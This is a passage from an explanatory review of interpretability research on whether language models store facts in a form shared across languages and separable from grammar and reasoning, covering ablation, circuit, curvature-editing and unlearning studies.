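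These predictions are hard to test. A model that answers correctly in two languages may have seen the fact in both during training, so agreement is weak evidence of a shared store. Disagreement is also ambiguous. An edit for "Canada" could fail to carry over to 加拿大, the country's Chinese name, even if both names normally lead the model to the same stored fact, just as a ROME edit for "toothache" failed to carry over to "tooth pain". A model might also retrieve the right city but fail to write its name in Chinese.

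### Signs of a shared form

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 translation and gap-filling tasks and used the logit lens to read its middle layers. They found English words there even when the task involved other languages, and concluded that the model uses English as an internal pivot between them. Dumas and colleagues then used activation patching to show that Llama 2 represents a concept separately from the language of its output. Wu and colleagues proposed the more general semantic hub hypothesis, that models share representations of meaning across languages and kinds of data.

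In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) looked for a form of facts that is shared across languages. They wrote questions about 2,619 facts in 17 languages, then tested LLaMA2-7B on the 12 languages it supports and the much smaller BLOOM-560M on the 7 it supports. In the middle layers, the hidden states for the same question in English and in another language had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are unrelated).

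That figure alone is weak evidence, because every prompt ended with a version of "The answer is:" and the experimenters compared the states at the last token. So they also compared the states for different questions. In LLaMA2, the states for a question about the capital of Canada in one language and a question about the official language of Spain in another began to diverge at around layer 9. The states for questions about the capitals of Canada and Spain stayed similar until layer 12. Those for two versions of the same question stayed similar until layer 28 of 32, when the model began to prepare an answer in the language of the prompt. The languages therefore seem to share a representation of the relation first and then of the particular answer.

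Similarity doesn't show that the model uses what the languages share. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether it does, using an antonym rather than a fact about the world. Gurnee and colleagues asked a Claude model, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 (small). It answered 大 (big), and in the middle layers the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When they swapped the directions for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the model's answer changed to 长 (long).

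The answer stayed in Chinese, and the readout also contained the word "Chinese", so the model may represent the output language separately. This is consistent with the swap of "Spanish" for "French" in Sonnet 4.5, after which the model answered "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked for the word for "hello" in the language of a Spanish passage.

In this one example, the antonym swap shows that English and Chinese share part of the representation and that the model uses that part. It does not prove that the model first represented the English word "big" and then translated it. The same internal state may make the model more likely to say "big" in English text and 大 in Chinese text. If so, the directions for the two words overlap, and the swap acted on the Chinese answer directly.

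### Switching off neurons found in English

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied a removal test to 12 relations in Llama 2, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother. For each relation, they ranked the neurons in the feed-forward blocks by how well their activity distinguished English prompts about that relation from prompts about others. They then set the top 3,000 neurons to zero, which was about 0.4% of the feed-forward neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model.

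Accuracy fell for most relations, even on 50 test facts about people or companies that had played no part in choosing the neurons. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The experimenters then translated the test questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Although they had found the neurons with English prompts alone, switching them off lowered accuracy in nearly all the languages. (The model did poorly in Chinese and Japanese to begin with, so it had less to lose there.)

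This is good evidence that recall uses some of the same mechanisms across languages. But the test facts involved new subjects, so the neurons must support a relation such as "is the chief executive of" rather than the specific link between Nvidia and Jensen Huang. A model could use the same neurons for that relation in every language and still store each fact separately in each language.

The neurons for one relation can also be involved in others. The sets for mothers and fathers shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, partly because the two sets of facts concerned many of the same people. Switching off the neurons for recalling a star's constellation also damaged recall of a landmark's continent. The model still recalled many facts with all 3,000 of a relation's neurons switched off, which suggests that it had other ways to retrieve them.

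### Answers that depend on the language of the question

The language of a question matters a great deal, though if models shared facts completely across languages, it would affect only how well they understood the question and phrased the answer. Wang and colleagues found that LLaMA2 and BLOOM often answered a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another, especially when one of the two was Arabic, Chinese or Korean. For example, when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 answered Toronto.

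Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed such differences through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points in training. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after an eighth of the training steps they studied and then hardly improved. Accuracy in most other languages remained far lower throughout. When the model answered correctly about a fact in another language, it almost always did so in English too, but it often answered correctly in English and incorrectly in other languages.

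The more training documents mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, the more likely the model was to recall it. Across all the languages, the logarithm of the number of these documents correlated at 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The pattern also held within single languages. In Russian, for example, the model recalled almost every fact that appeared in more than 1,000 documents. This is some evidence against a single store of facts, because if facts passed freely from English into Russian, their frequency in Russian text should hardly matter.

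The model did recall some rare facts. For each language, the experimenters found the number of documents that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed. In Korean, this threshold was 402 documents, but the model recalled 238 facts that appeared in fewer. The experimenters attribute most such cases to transfer from English, which happened mainly early in training. They describe the transfer as limited.

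It could be more important than that suggests for languages with little training text. The best threshold for Arabic was 3,485 documents, which is very high for a mostly English corpus. Nearly all of this rule's errors were rare facts that the model recalled anyway, so the rule probably predicted failure for almost every fact. Much of what OLMo knows in Arabic may therefore come from elsewhere.

But some of these successes could be guesses. They were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on or which religion a person follows, where it is easier to be right by luck. Liu and colleagues point out that such answers are usually names, which transfer easily between languages. The hidden states for these facts also resembled their English counterparts more closely than did the states for rare facts that the model got wrong, which supports real transfer.

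Facts may transfer between languages that share the Latin alphabet without a language-neutral store. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so a link between the names in one language is also a link in the other. Document counts cannot separate the two languages either. Transfer between different scripts is better evidence of a store that does not depend on spelling, and OLMo showed a narrower range of transfer between scripts.

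The clearest test would use facts that appear in only one language in a model's training data, like the Portuguese village's patron saint in the invented example at the beginning. ECLeKTic, a benchmark from Google researchers, approximates this with facts that have a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages. Models have often failed to give these facts in the other languages. This is imperfect because a fact without a Wikipedia article in Korean may still appear elsewhere in Korean text.

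Yin and colleagues found that language models often answered questions about a country such as China better in English than in the country's own language.

### Failed recall and failed translation

A model that has learned a fact may still answer a Korean question about it incorrectly, either because it fails to retrieve the fact from the question or because it retrieves the fact but fails to express the answer in Korean. The error would be evidence against a store of facts shared across languages only if the model had the fact in no form that Korean questions can use.

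Wang and colleagues examined facts that a model gave correctly in English but not in another language. They used the logit lens to track how highly the correct answer ranked at each layer. On average, its rank rose in the middle layers much as it did when the model answered correctly. For the question about Canada, "Ottawa" appeared in English before the Chinese word for Toronto overtook it in the last layers. This suggests that the model recalled the fact but failed to translate it, although an average doesn't show what share of the errors followed this pattern.

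To repair these errors, they replaced the last layers with one linear function for each language:

$$h_{\text{final}} \approx W h_n + b$$

Here $h_n$ is the hidden state at layer $n$, with $n = 30$ for LLaMA2 and $n = 21$ for BLOOM. $W$ and $b$ were fitted on 25 facts per relation that the model already answered correctly. The table gives average accuracy across languages for this shortcut and several alternatives.

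| Method | LLaMA2-7B | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Linear shortcut | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 25 facts per relation and language | 72.3% | 31.7% |
| Translating the question into English and the answer back | 53.9% | 28.0% |
| Reading the top word at the shortcut's layer and translating it | 13.9% | 15.7% |

The shortcut removed about a sixth of the errors in each model. The test included the facts used to fit the shortcut, but they could not have contributed to this gain because the models had already answered them correctly. Where the shortcut corrected an error, the information needed for the right answer was present before the last layers, and the processing in those layers led to the wrong answer. Most errors remained, so either the last layers cause only some of the errors or a linear function is too simple to correct what they do.

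The poor result in the last row is weak evidence against an English answer in the middle layers, because LLaMA2 has already begun switching to the output language by layer 30, and the top token is often only a piece of a name.

In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the two kinds of failure. They asked Llama-3.2-3B about 477 facts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered correctly in 21.3% of cases. In 21.7% of the failures, the correct English answer ranked first at around layer 21, but the correct word in the target language never did. In the other 78.3%, neither answer ranked first.

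*Lost in Multilinguality* instead puts the main fault in the final step, but the two studies counted different errors. Wang and colleagues looked only at facts that the model could give in English, which excludes most cases where it did not know the fact at all. Lu and colleagues classified all the wrong answers, apparently including those to questions that this small model could not answer in English either. That difference would by itself lead us to expect a larger share of recall failures, though the models and prompts differed too.

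Lu and colleagues then tried to repair each kind of failure by steering. For translation failures, they took the difference between the model's average state when translating words and its average state when recalling facts, and added it at layer 21. This made the model behave more as it does when asked to translate. In cases where the right English answer had appeared internally, the share of correct final answers rose from 39.6% to 67.7%, with the largest effect in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. When asked directly to translate the answers, the model succeeded in only 56.1% of cases, so some of its factual errors probably came from gaps in vocabulary.

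The recall failures seem to begin earlier. At the last position of English prompts, the word for the relation, such as "religion" in a question about Thailand, often becomes readable before the answer does. At layer 16, this happened in 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. To strengthen this stage, the experimenters averaged the model's hidden states over prompts that contained five worked examples and added the average at layer 3.

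Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average and by up to 37.6 points in the weakest language. Fine-tuning and putting five examples in the prompt both worked better overall, but the vectors give better evidence about whether the model had stored the facts. Each vector was an average over many relations and languages, so it could hardly contain the religion of Thailand or the instrument of a particular musician. If adding it produced the right answer, the model must already have had the fact, or at least enough information to infer it.

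Much of the disagreement between languages is therefore compatible with a shared store of facts that the model accesses poorly in some languages. The OLMo results fit this explanation if a fact's frequency in Russian partly determines how well Russian names connect to the store, but they would also fit a model that learns some facts separately in Russian. The repairs don't show which explanation is right for the errors they didn't fix.

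### Parts that serve one language

A model with a shared store of facts would still need components that handle particular languages. Several groups have found neurons that respond to one language, mostly in the first and last few layers. The relation neurons that Liu, Chen and colleagues found were mostly in the middle layers. One would expect this arrangement if a model converts text into a shared form, retrieves the fact and then converts the result back.

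Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, tried to separate the parts of a model that languages share from the parts specific to one language by damaging them. They trained six models, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, further on English, Chinese and French, then estimated how much each model's predictions in each language depended on each weight. They then set to zero either the top 1% of the weights that mattered in all three languages or the top 1% of those that mattered especially in one.

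Damaging the shared set had severe effects. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity on English text rose from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million, so the model could no longer usefully predict text. Damaging a language-specific set had milder and more selective effects. Removing the shared set also made the hidden states for the three languages overlap more, so the set must help to keep them apart as well as hold what the languages have in common.

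The study was mainly designed to compare models with brains. The experimenters used each model's hidden states to predict brain scans of 112 people as they listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Damaging the shared set reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60%. Damage to a language-specific set weakened the predictions most for native speakers of that language, and damage to the English or French set weakened them more for speakers of the other language than for Chinese speakers.

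None of this measures factual recall. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that damaging the shared set impaired the model so severely that its loss of ability to predict brain activity could reflect general failure. The language-specific lesions would be more useful for studying facts. If a model without its French set could no longer produce French but still answered French questions correctly by choosing from a list of pictures or numbers, that would suggest that its facts are stored outside that set.

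### Sharing by degrees

Languages may also share a representation only partly. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied the helpful character that chat models adopt by default. For each of 31 languages, they took Qwen3-32B's average hidden state when it responded as this character and subtracted the average when it played other roles. They then compared the resulting directions with the English one.

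The cosine similarity ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with an average of 0.743. Two independent measurements in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili 0.886, so random variation explains little of the gap. The similarity was generally higher for languages with more text on the web. Chinese was an exception at 0.621, even though Qwen3 comes from a Chinese company and was presumably trained on a lot of Chinese text. Another model translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations, so errors in them may account for some of the difference in languages such as Swahili.

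A model could share facts across languages more fully than it shares a persona. These figures are also not comparable with the 0.8 that Wang and colleagues found between whole hidden states. Whole states contain much that any two prompts have in common, and subtracting one average from another removes most of it. The result does show that a direction found in English need not be the one the model uses in Swahili. Anyone who finds a direction for truth or for a particular fact in English would have to test it in other languages before calling it language-neutral.

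### Neutral, or English in disguise?

Researchers who agree that models represent facts in a form shared across languages disagree about what that form is. Lu and colleagues describe an "English-centric" process in which the model recalls the fact in English and then translates the answer. Wang and colleagues think models work in a concept space of their own, which need not match any one language.

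Their two models illustrate the disagreement. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training data, and the logit lens showed mostly English words in its middle and upper layers. English made up 31.3% of BLOOM's training data, and the logit lens showed a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. Within each model, the mixture was similar whichever language the question was in. The shared form may reflect the mix of languages in the training data, but this comparison is limited evidence because BLOOM is also more than ten times smaller than LLaMA2 and its hidden states are harder to interpret.

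The English words are weaker evidence than they appear, because the logit lens can only return words. Even a language-neutral representation of a dog would appear as some word, and in a model trained mostly on English that word would probably be "dog". A neutral form could therefore easily produce English in the readout, although Lu and colleagues expected it to produce no consistent pattern of languages. Readouts can also look alike when the underlying representations differ. When Yoo and colleagues applied the J-lens to their persona directions, the leading word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages, even though the directions differed considerably.

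The tests of learning and deletion do not resolve the dispute either, as these predictions show:

| Experiment | One neutral store | One English store, with translation | A store for each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach a fact in Turkish and ask for it in Korean | The model knows it | The model knows it, if both translations work | The model does not know it |
| Delete a fact through English prompts | It disappears everywhere | It disappears everywhere | It disappears only in English |
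| Switch off relation neurons found with Japanese prompts | Recall suffers in all languages | English suffers less, if many of the neurons only translate | Recall suffers only in Japanese |
| Ask in Spanish about things that share an English name | No unusual confusion | Some confusion between them | No unusual confusion |

Teaching a model a fact or deleting one can show whether languages share a store of knowledge or have separate ones, but the results are nearly the same whether a shared store is language-neutral or English. Liu, Chen and colleagues suggested that the neurons they found using English had their effect because the model translates questions into English, but a neutral store would explain the effect equally well. Repeating the experiment with neurons found using Japanese would better distinguish the two explanations.

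The last row of the table is about English words that happen to have two meanings. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, while Spanish has a separate word for each, *murciélago* and *bate*. If a model had to go through the English word to answer a question in Spanish, it should sometimes confuse the two meanings. A model that never confused them would be using something that carries more information than the English word.

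This would not settle the question, because models also use context to distinguish the two meanings of "bat" in English. Someone could argue that the shared form is the English word *in its context*. The claim that the model thinks in English would then mean little more than that its concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, which most supporters of a neutral concept space could accept. Training several models on the same texts, with a different dominant language each time, would help. If a model trained mostly on Korean showed Korean words in its middle layers and passed other languages through them, the pivot would be whichever language was most common in training.

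### Shared between languages, but still tied to words

A form that favours no particular language could still depend on language in general. The state that gave the Chinese answer 大 responded to the English words "long" and "longer", so Chinese and English share it. But the experimenters could find and change it only because it was close to something the model could say, so it could be an unspoken word that works equally well in every language.

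Moving between languages may rely heavily on such words. Translation was one of the abilities that declined most when Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active J-lens directions from Sonnet 4.5. If a Korean question reaches a fact through the same word-like states, then facts could carry over between languages *because* the model represents them in something like words. Testing this would require removing those states and asking for the same facts in several languages, using multiple-choice questions so that the model does not have to produce the answers itself.

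## Removing language or memory to see what survives

The removal test gives its strongest evidence when one lesion harms only factual recall and another harms only verbal reasoning, a pattern neurologists call a double dissociation. With only the first lesion, recall might simply be more fragile than reasoning. If removing some neurons ruins a model's recall of capital cities but not its ability to solve syllogisms, any damage of that size might have affected recall first. A second lesion that ruined syllogisms but spared capitals would count against this explanation, because if recall were more fragile, it should have been damaged too.

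### What people with aphasia can still do

Much of this research is inspired by the brain. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes formal competence, which covers grammar and the forms and meanings of words, from functional competence, which covers what people need to use language in the world, including reasoning and factual knowledge. A stroke can cause global aphasia, in which people lose almost all ability to produce or understand language, yet some of them can still do arithmetic, play chess, use their knowledge of the world and reason about cause and effect. In brain scans, the areas that respond when people read sentences do not respond when they do sums or logic. Some neuroscientists dispute how much the scans show, and others question the distinction itself. Even if the evidence holds, it is an imperfect guide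 to language models, because a person with aphasia can look at a chessboard, while a language model receives every problem as text. The human evidence also separates language from knowledge and reasoning together, so it doesn't show whether knowledge can be separated from reasoning.

### Removing a model's language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave models 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded every number in the hidden states after each layer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, which makes 131,072 "units". They scored each unit by how reliably it was more active for sentences:

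$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{sentences}} - \bar{x}_{\text{non-words}}}{\sqrt{s^2_{\text{sentences}}/240 + s^2_{\text{non-words}}/240}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the unit's average activity and $s^2$ its variance. The experimenters then set the highest-scoring units to zero in ten models of up to 13 billion parameters.

Removing language units that made up 0.125% of all units, about 164 in the Llama model, lowered scores on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. With 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool". With random units removed instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Removing language units hurt the ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a review is positive far more than it hurt some other tasks. Both were among the abilities that survived J-space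 removal in Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that language units and unspoken words are different things, although the models also differ.

The same approach did not reliably find units for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that were more active during hard arithmetic than easy arithmetic, but removing these units had the expected effect on mathematics questions in only three of ten models.

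AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge a basic limitation of the language lesions as evidence about knowledge. A model without its language units cannot understand its input, so it fails every task posed in words, even though its weights may still contain the link between France and Paris.

Removing parts of a model can also damage some aspects of language more than others. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tried to reproduce two kinds of aphasia: Broca's, which breaks grammar, and Wernicke's, which leaves speech fluent but incoherent. Removing chosen attention heads produced the intended kind of output in 38 of 42 settings, while removing individual weights succeeded in 25. Because a classifier that recognises aphasic text guided the choice of what to remove, the result shows that such lesions exist but doesn't show that models naturally divide along these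 lines. It still suggests that a lesion can disrupt what a model talks about without destroying its grammar.

### Did the lesions remove language or just break the model?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object that zeroing a unit can damage a model for reasons unrelated to the unit's function. Activations are rarely exactly zero, so zeroing one may give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Some "outlier" neurons are also up to 20 times as active as others in the same layer, and just rounding their values can ruin a model. If the language units included a few of these outliers, removing them would wreck the model's output even if they had nothing to do with language. The comparison with random units does not rule this out, because a random sample would contain few outliers. The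 random controls in the lesions by natural language have the same weakness.

Hanna and colleagues think the selection method was likely to pick outliers because of their size. This part of their objection seems too strong, because multiplying a unit's activity by 20 multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for $t$ equally, so a unit does not score higher just for being large. But the method doesn't exclude outliers either. The best check would be to remove units whose activity is equally large but that respond no more to sentences than to non-words.

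Zeroing is not always misleading. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component at a time, in five models of about a billion parameters. Setting the weights to their average instead gave qualitatively similar results. But these lesions did not target the units most active for language, so the result only partly answers the objection to zeroing.

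### Comparing circuits

Instead of zeroing units, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits. A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that is enough to perform a task. For the prompt "France, whose capital,", the experimenters also run a version with "Italy". They then rerun the French prompt but replace everything outside the proposed circuit with what the model computed for Italy. If the model still prefers "Paris" to "Rome", the circuit contains most of what the task needs. They measure this as

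$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the whole model's preference for the right answer, $m_\emptyset$ its preference when everything comes from the Italian run, and $m_C$ its preference when only the circuit is intact. If the three values were 10, −10 and 7, for example, $F$ would be 17/20, or 0.85. For each task, Hanna and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that reached this level.

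They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The five formal tasks included making verbs agree with their subjects and forming the plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included recalling capitals, tracking which box an object is in and picking a year later than a given one. They compared circuits by the share of connections they had in common and by how well one task's circuit performed the other task, measured by the same $F$.

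| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median success on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Two grammar tasks share hardly more connections than a grammar task and a reasoning task do, so the overlap gives little support for a single language network. The other measure shows some separation between the two kinds of task. Hanna and colleagues give it more weight because it depends mainly on the most important connections, whereas overlap counts every connection equally. Even so, a typical circuit performs poorly on other tasks of its own kind.

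The two fact-recall tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, had an overlap of 0.43. When grouped by success on other tasks, they clustered apart from both the grammar tasks and the other functional tasks. We would expect this if recall had its own mechanism, but the two tasks are nearly the same, both concern geography, and the study included no other kind of fact.

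Every circuit also included all of the model's feed-forward blocks, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran between these blocks. Much of the localisation research places facts in them. If facts are there, they are in parts that the model also uses for grammar and reasoning, and separating the facts would mean dividing individual blocks.

### Swapping neurons in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examined individual neurons inside these blocks. It used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem had a nearly identical twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. To find the neurons that mattered for a task, the researchers estimated how much each neuron's change between the twins affected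 the answer. They took the top 0.1% of neurons from one task and, while the model worked on a different task, gave those neurons the values they would have had on the twin problem.

Swapping neurons chosen for a language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percentage points, but by less than 0.5 points on tasks outside language. Swapping neurons chosen for a formal reasoning task lowered accuracy by 32.0 points on other formal tasks and by 3.0 points elsewhere. This is a double dissociation between language and reasoning. The swaps did not force any activation to an unnatural value.

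The swap could miss neurons that handle grammar, though, because the two addition problems have the same grammar. These neurons should have nearly the same values in both problems, so swapping them would change almost nothing, even if the model needed them to read the problem. The experimenters repeated the test in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, by setting the neurons to zero instead. Zeroing the language neurons lowered scores by 8.5 points on language tasks and 0.7 points on other tasks, so this limitation does not explain the result in that model.

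They also scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, so they could have missed neurons whose main effect comes earlier, when the model processes the question. That may be why these models could still reason without their language neurons, while the models in the earlier lesion study could hardly produce a sentence. The separation also weakens as the lesion grows. In Qwen2.5-32B, swapping the top 5% of neurons lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it.

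Of the four domains, physical reasoning comes closest to testing factual recall, because the model has to know that charcoal absorbs light or that an iron chain sinks. None of the domains tests recall of facts such as capitals. Swapping the neurons for physical reasoning tasks lowered scores by 16.0 points on other physical tasks and 4.1 elsewhere, and the model drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. So everyday knowledge about objects, or the ability to apply it, can fail while grammar survives. The experiment does not separate the knowledge from the reasoning that uses it.

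### Separate regions for language and arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar division without removing anything. They trained a linear probe to distinguish ordinary text from simple sums. The probe was 100% accurate on new examples at every layer after the initial embedding, even though some of the sums were in words ("three times one minus two equals?") and some of the ordinary questions had numbers for answers ("What is the atomic number of hydrogen?").

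Perfect separation is less impressive than it sounds, because a difference in format is apparently enough to produce it. The same kind of probe also perfectly separated sums written in digits from sums written in words. At every layer, the probe placed arithmetic word problems with language rather than arithmetic, and by a measure of distance they formed a cluster of their own. The models therefore don't seem to translate a word problem into the state that they use for "1+2=?" and then solve it there. Kisako and colleagues did not test the division with an intervention.

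### Why memorised text lies in flat directions

The removal experiment most directly relevant to stored facts began as a way to stop models from reciting their training data. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted the components of a model's weights by curvature.

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Curvature describes how quickly the loss rises when one moves the weights away from their trained values. For a small step of size $\epsilon$ in direction $d$, starting where the loss is at a minimum,

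$$L(\theta + \epsilon d) \approx L(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, d^{T} H d$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the loss. If $d^{T}Hd$ is large, a small step in that direction does a lot of damage. If it is close to zero, the direction is flat and the step hardly matters.

Earlier research found that memorised examples have *high* curvature, because reciting a passage exactly depends on precise weights. Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging over many texts reverses this. Suppose a model has memorised 1,000 passages, and each depends on its own direction, with a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on the others. Averaged over all the passages, each of these directions has a curvature of only 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of just 1 on every passage, so its average is also 1, ten times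 that of each memorised direction.

The full Hessian is far too large to compute, so the experimenters used a standard approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$, it needs two smaller matrices, which they estimated from about 20 million tokens of text. $A$ describes which patterns of activity commonly enter $W$, and $G$ describes which changes in its output affect the loss. The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ and $u_i$ of $G$ are the main patterns in each, and they divide $W$ into simple components:

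$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{T}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{T} W v_j$$

Each component responds to one input pattern and produces one output pattern. Its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$, the product of the eigenvalues for those two patterns, so it is high when the input is common and the output strongly affects the loss. In two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and set the rest to zero. Ranking the components doesn't require a list of memorised passages, although they used such passages to choose which layers to edit.

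### What the edit removed

Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly, for 48 tokens. Afterwards it could do so for 3.4%. General prediction got somewhat worse, with perplexity rising from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities fell by very different amounts:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
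| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The two rows on factual questions are the most useful to compare. TriviaQA, for example, can test memory, or it can test reading if the experimenter adds the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model could still answer from the page, so it must still understand such questions and be able to phrase the answers. It lost some of its ability to supply facts from its weights. This is one of the better results on the removal test, although recall declined without collapsing.

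This result is also only half of a double dissociation, because Merullo and colleagues did not find an edit that damages logic and leaves recall intact. Recall might just be more fragile than logic. Removing J-space is not such an edit either, because it harmed both trivia recall and two-hop reasoning.

Arithmetic suffered more than factual recall did, so the results do not support a simple division between knowledge and reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original, correctly finding 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. The error was in a calculation that the model did not write out. Models may memorise sums, or they may calculate them with precise mechanisms that they use for little else. Merullo and colleagues cannot tell which, and they accept that flat directions may contain sophisticated structure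 as well as memories.

### Are facts memories or something in between?

On these figures, facts fall between recitation and reasoning, and closer to reasoning. But the comparison is uneven, because reciting 48 tokens requires 48 correct predictions in a row, while a factual answer may need only one or two. A model that got each token right 95% of the time would recite only about 9% of the 48-token passages perfectly. Length can't explain the whole difference, though, because exact recall of the last eight tokens of famous quotations also fell, from 99.9% to 16.1%.

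The average for factual questions also hides a wide range. When Merullo and colleagues divided facts by relation, recall of a country's largest city changed by only a few points, while recall of companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original level. The relations that suffered most were roughly those whose subjects and answers appear together least often in text. (The ordering came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data, so it is approximate.)

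This pattern follows from the method. A fact that appears in many texts contributes repeatedly to the average curvature, so the edit keeps the components that support it. A fact that rarely appears looks like a memorised passage. The edit therefore separates weights used for many texts from weights used for few, and facts depend on both kinds. A model may store "Paris is the capital of France" in weights as widely used as those for grammar, and the name of an obscure chief executive in weights more like those for a memorised quotation.

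### Do forgotten facts come back?

Researchers can use unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget particular material, to check whether facts the model no longer recalls are still in its weights.

Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that is trained on examples of the text to be forgotten and learns which individual weights to switch off. Before unlearning, the model recited both the famous quotations and the kind of passages BalancedSubnet trained on almost perfectly. Afterwards, it recited only 6.0% of those passages exactly but could still complete 60.0% of the quotations. Neither method erased everything it targeted. When they changed the position of the text in the prompt, the average length of memorised text they could extract rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens for the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 for BalancedSubnet. Merullo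 and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that further training would probably bring some of the text back.

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only blocks access to them. They made models unlearn a set of facts that nobody could infer from one another, then retrained the models on some of them and asked about the rest. Retraining could not have taught the models the remaining facts, yet accuracy on those facts recovered to 88% of what it was before unlearning. Most of the unlearned facts must still have been in the weights, and the unlearning had mainly blocked access to them.

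Lynch and colleagues found similar evidence using probes. They examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The probes recovered facts about the books roughly as well from its hidden states as from those of the original model. This evidence is weaker than the retraining result, because the probes may have detected only which answers sound more like the books.

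If a model's weights still hold material it has unlearned, that material should be harder to restore in a new model that never had those weights. In 2025, Lee and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the outputs of one that had unlearned an ability, and found that the ability was much harder to restore in the new model than in the original.

The curvature edit that left OLMo unable to recall companies' chief executives may have removed the links between names and companies, or only the model's ability to retrieve them. Retraining the edited model on half of those facts and testing it on the other half would help distinguish these possibilities.

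### Models built with a separate memory

Some developers build a fact store into the model from the start. Because they design the separation, its success shows that a language model can work this way, not that ordinary training produces such a division. Three designs differ mainly in how the model finds what it has stored:

| Design | Where the added memory is | How the model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
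| Memory layers (Meta, 2024) | A large trainable table that replaces some feed-forward blocks | It compares its hidden state with the table's keys and reads the few best matches |
| Engram (DeepSeek, 2026) | A table of trained vectors beside the usual layers | A fixed formula turns the last few tokens into an address |
| Limited-memory models (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) | A database outside the model | The model writes a query that names the subject and the relation |

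When DeepSeek switched off Engram's table in a trained model, the model lost most of its recall on factual tests but much less of its reading comprehension. This loss was larger and more selective than the one the curvature edit caused in OLMo. Meta's researchers reported that memory layers also helped most on factual questions. But neither design forces the model to store facts in the table, because the remaining feed-forward blocks can still learn them.

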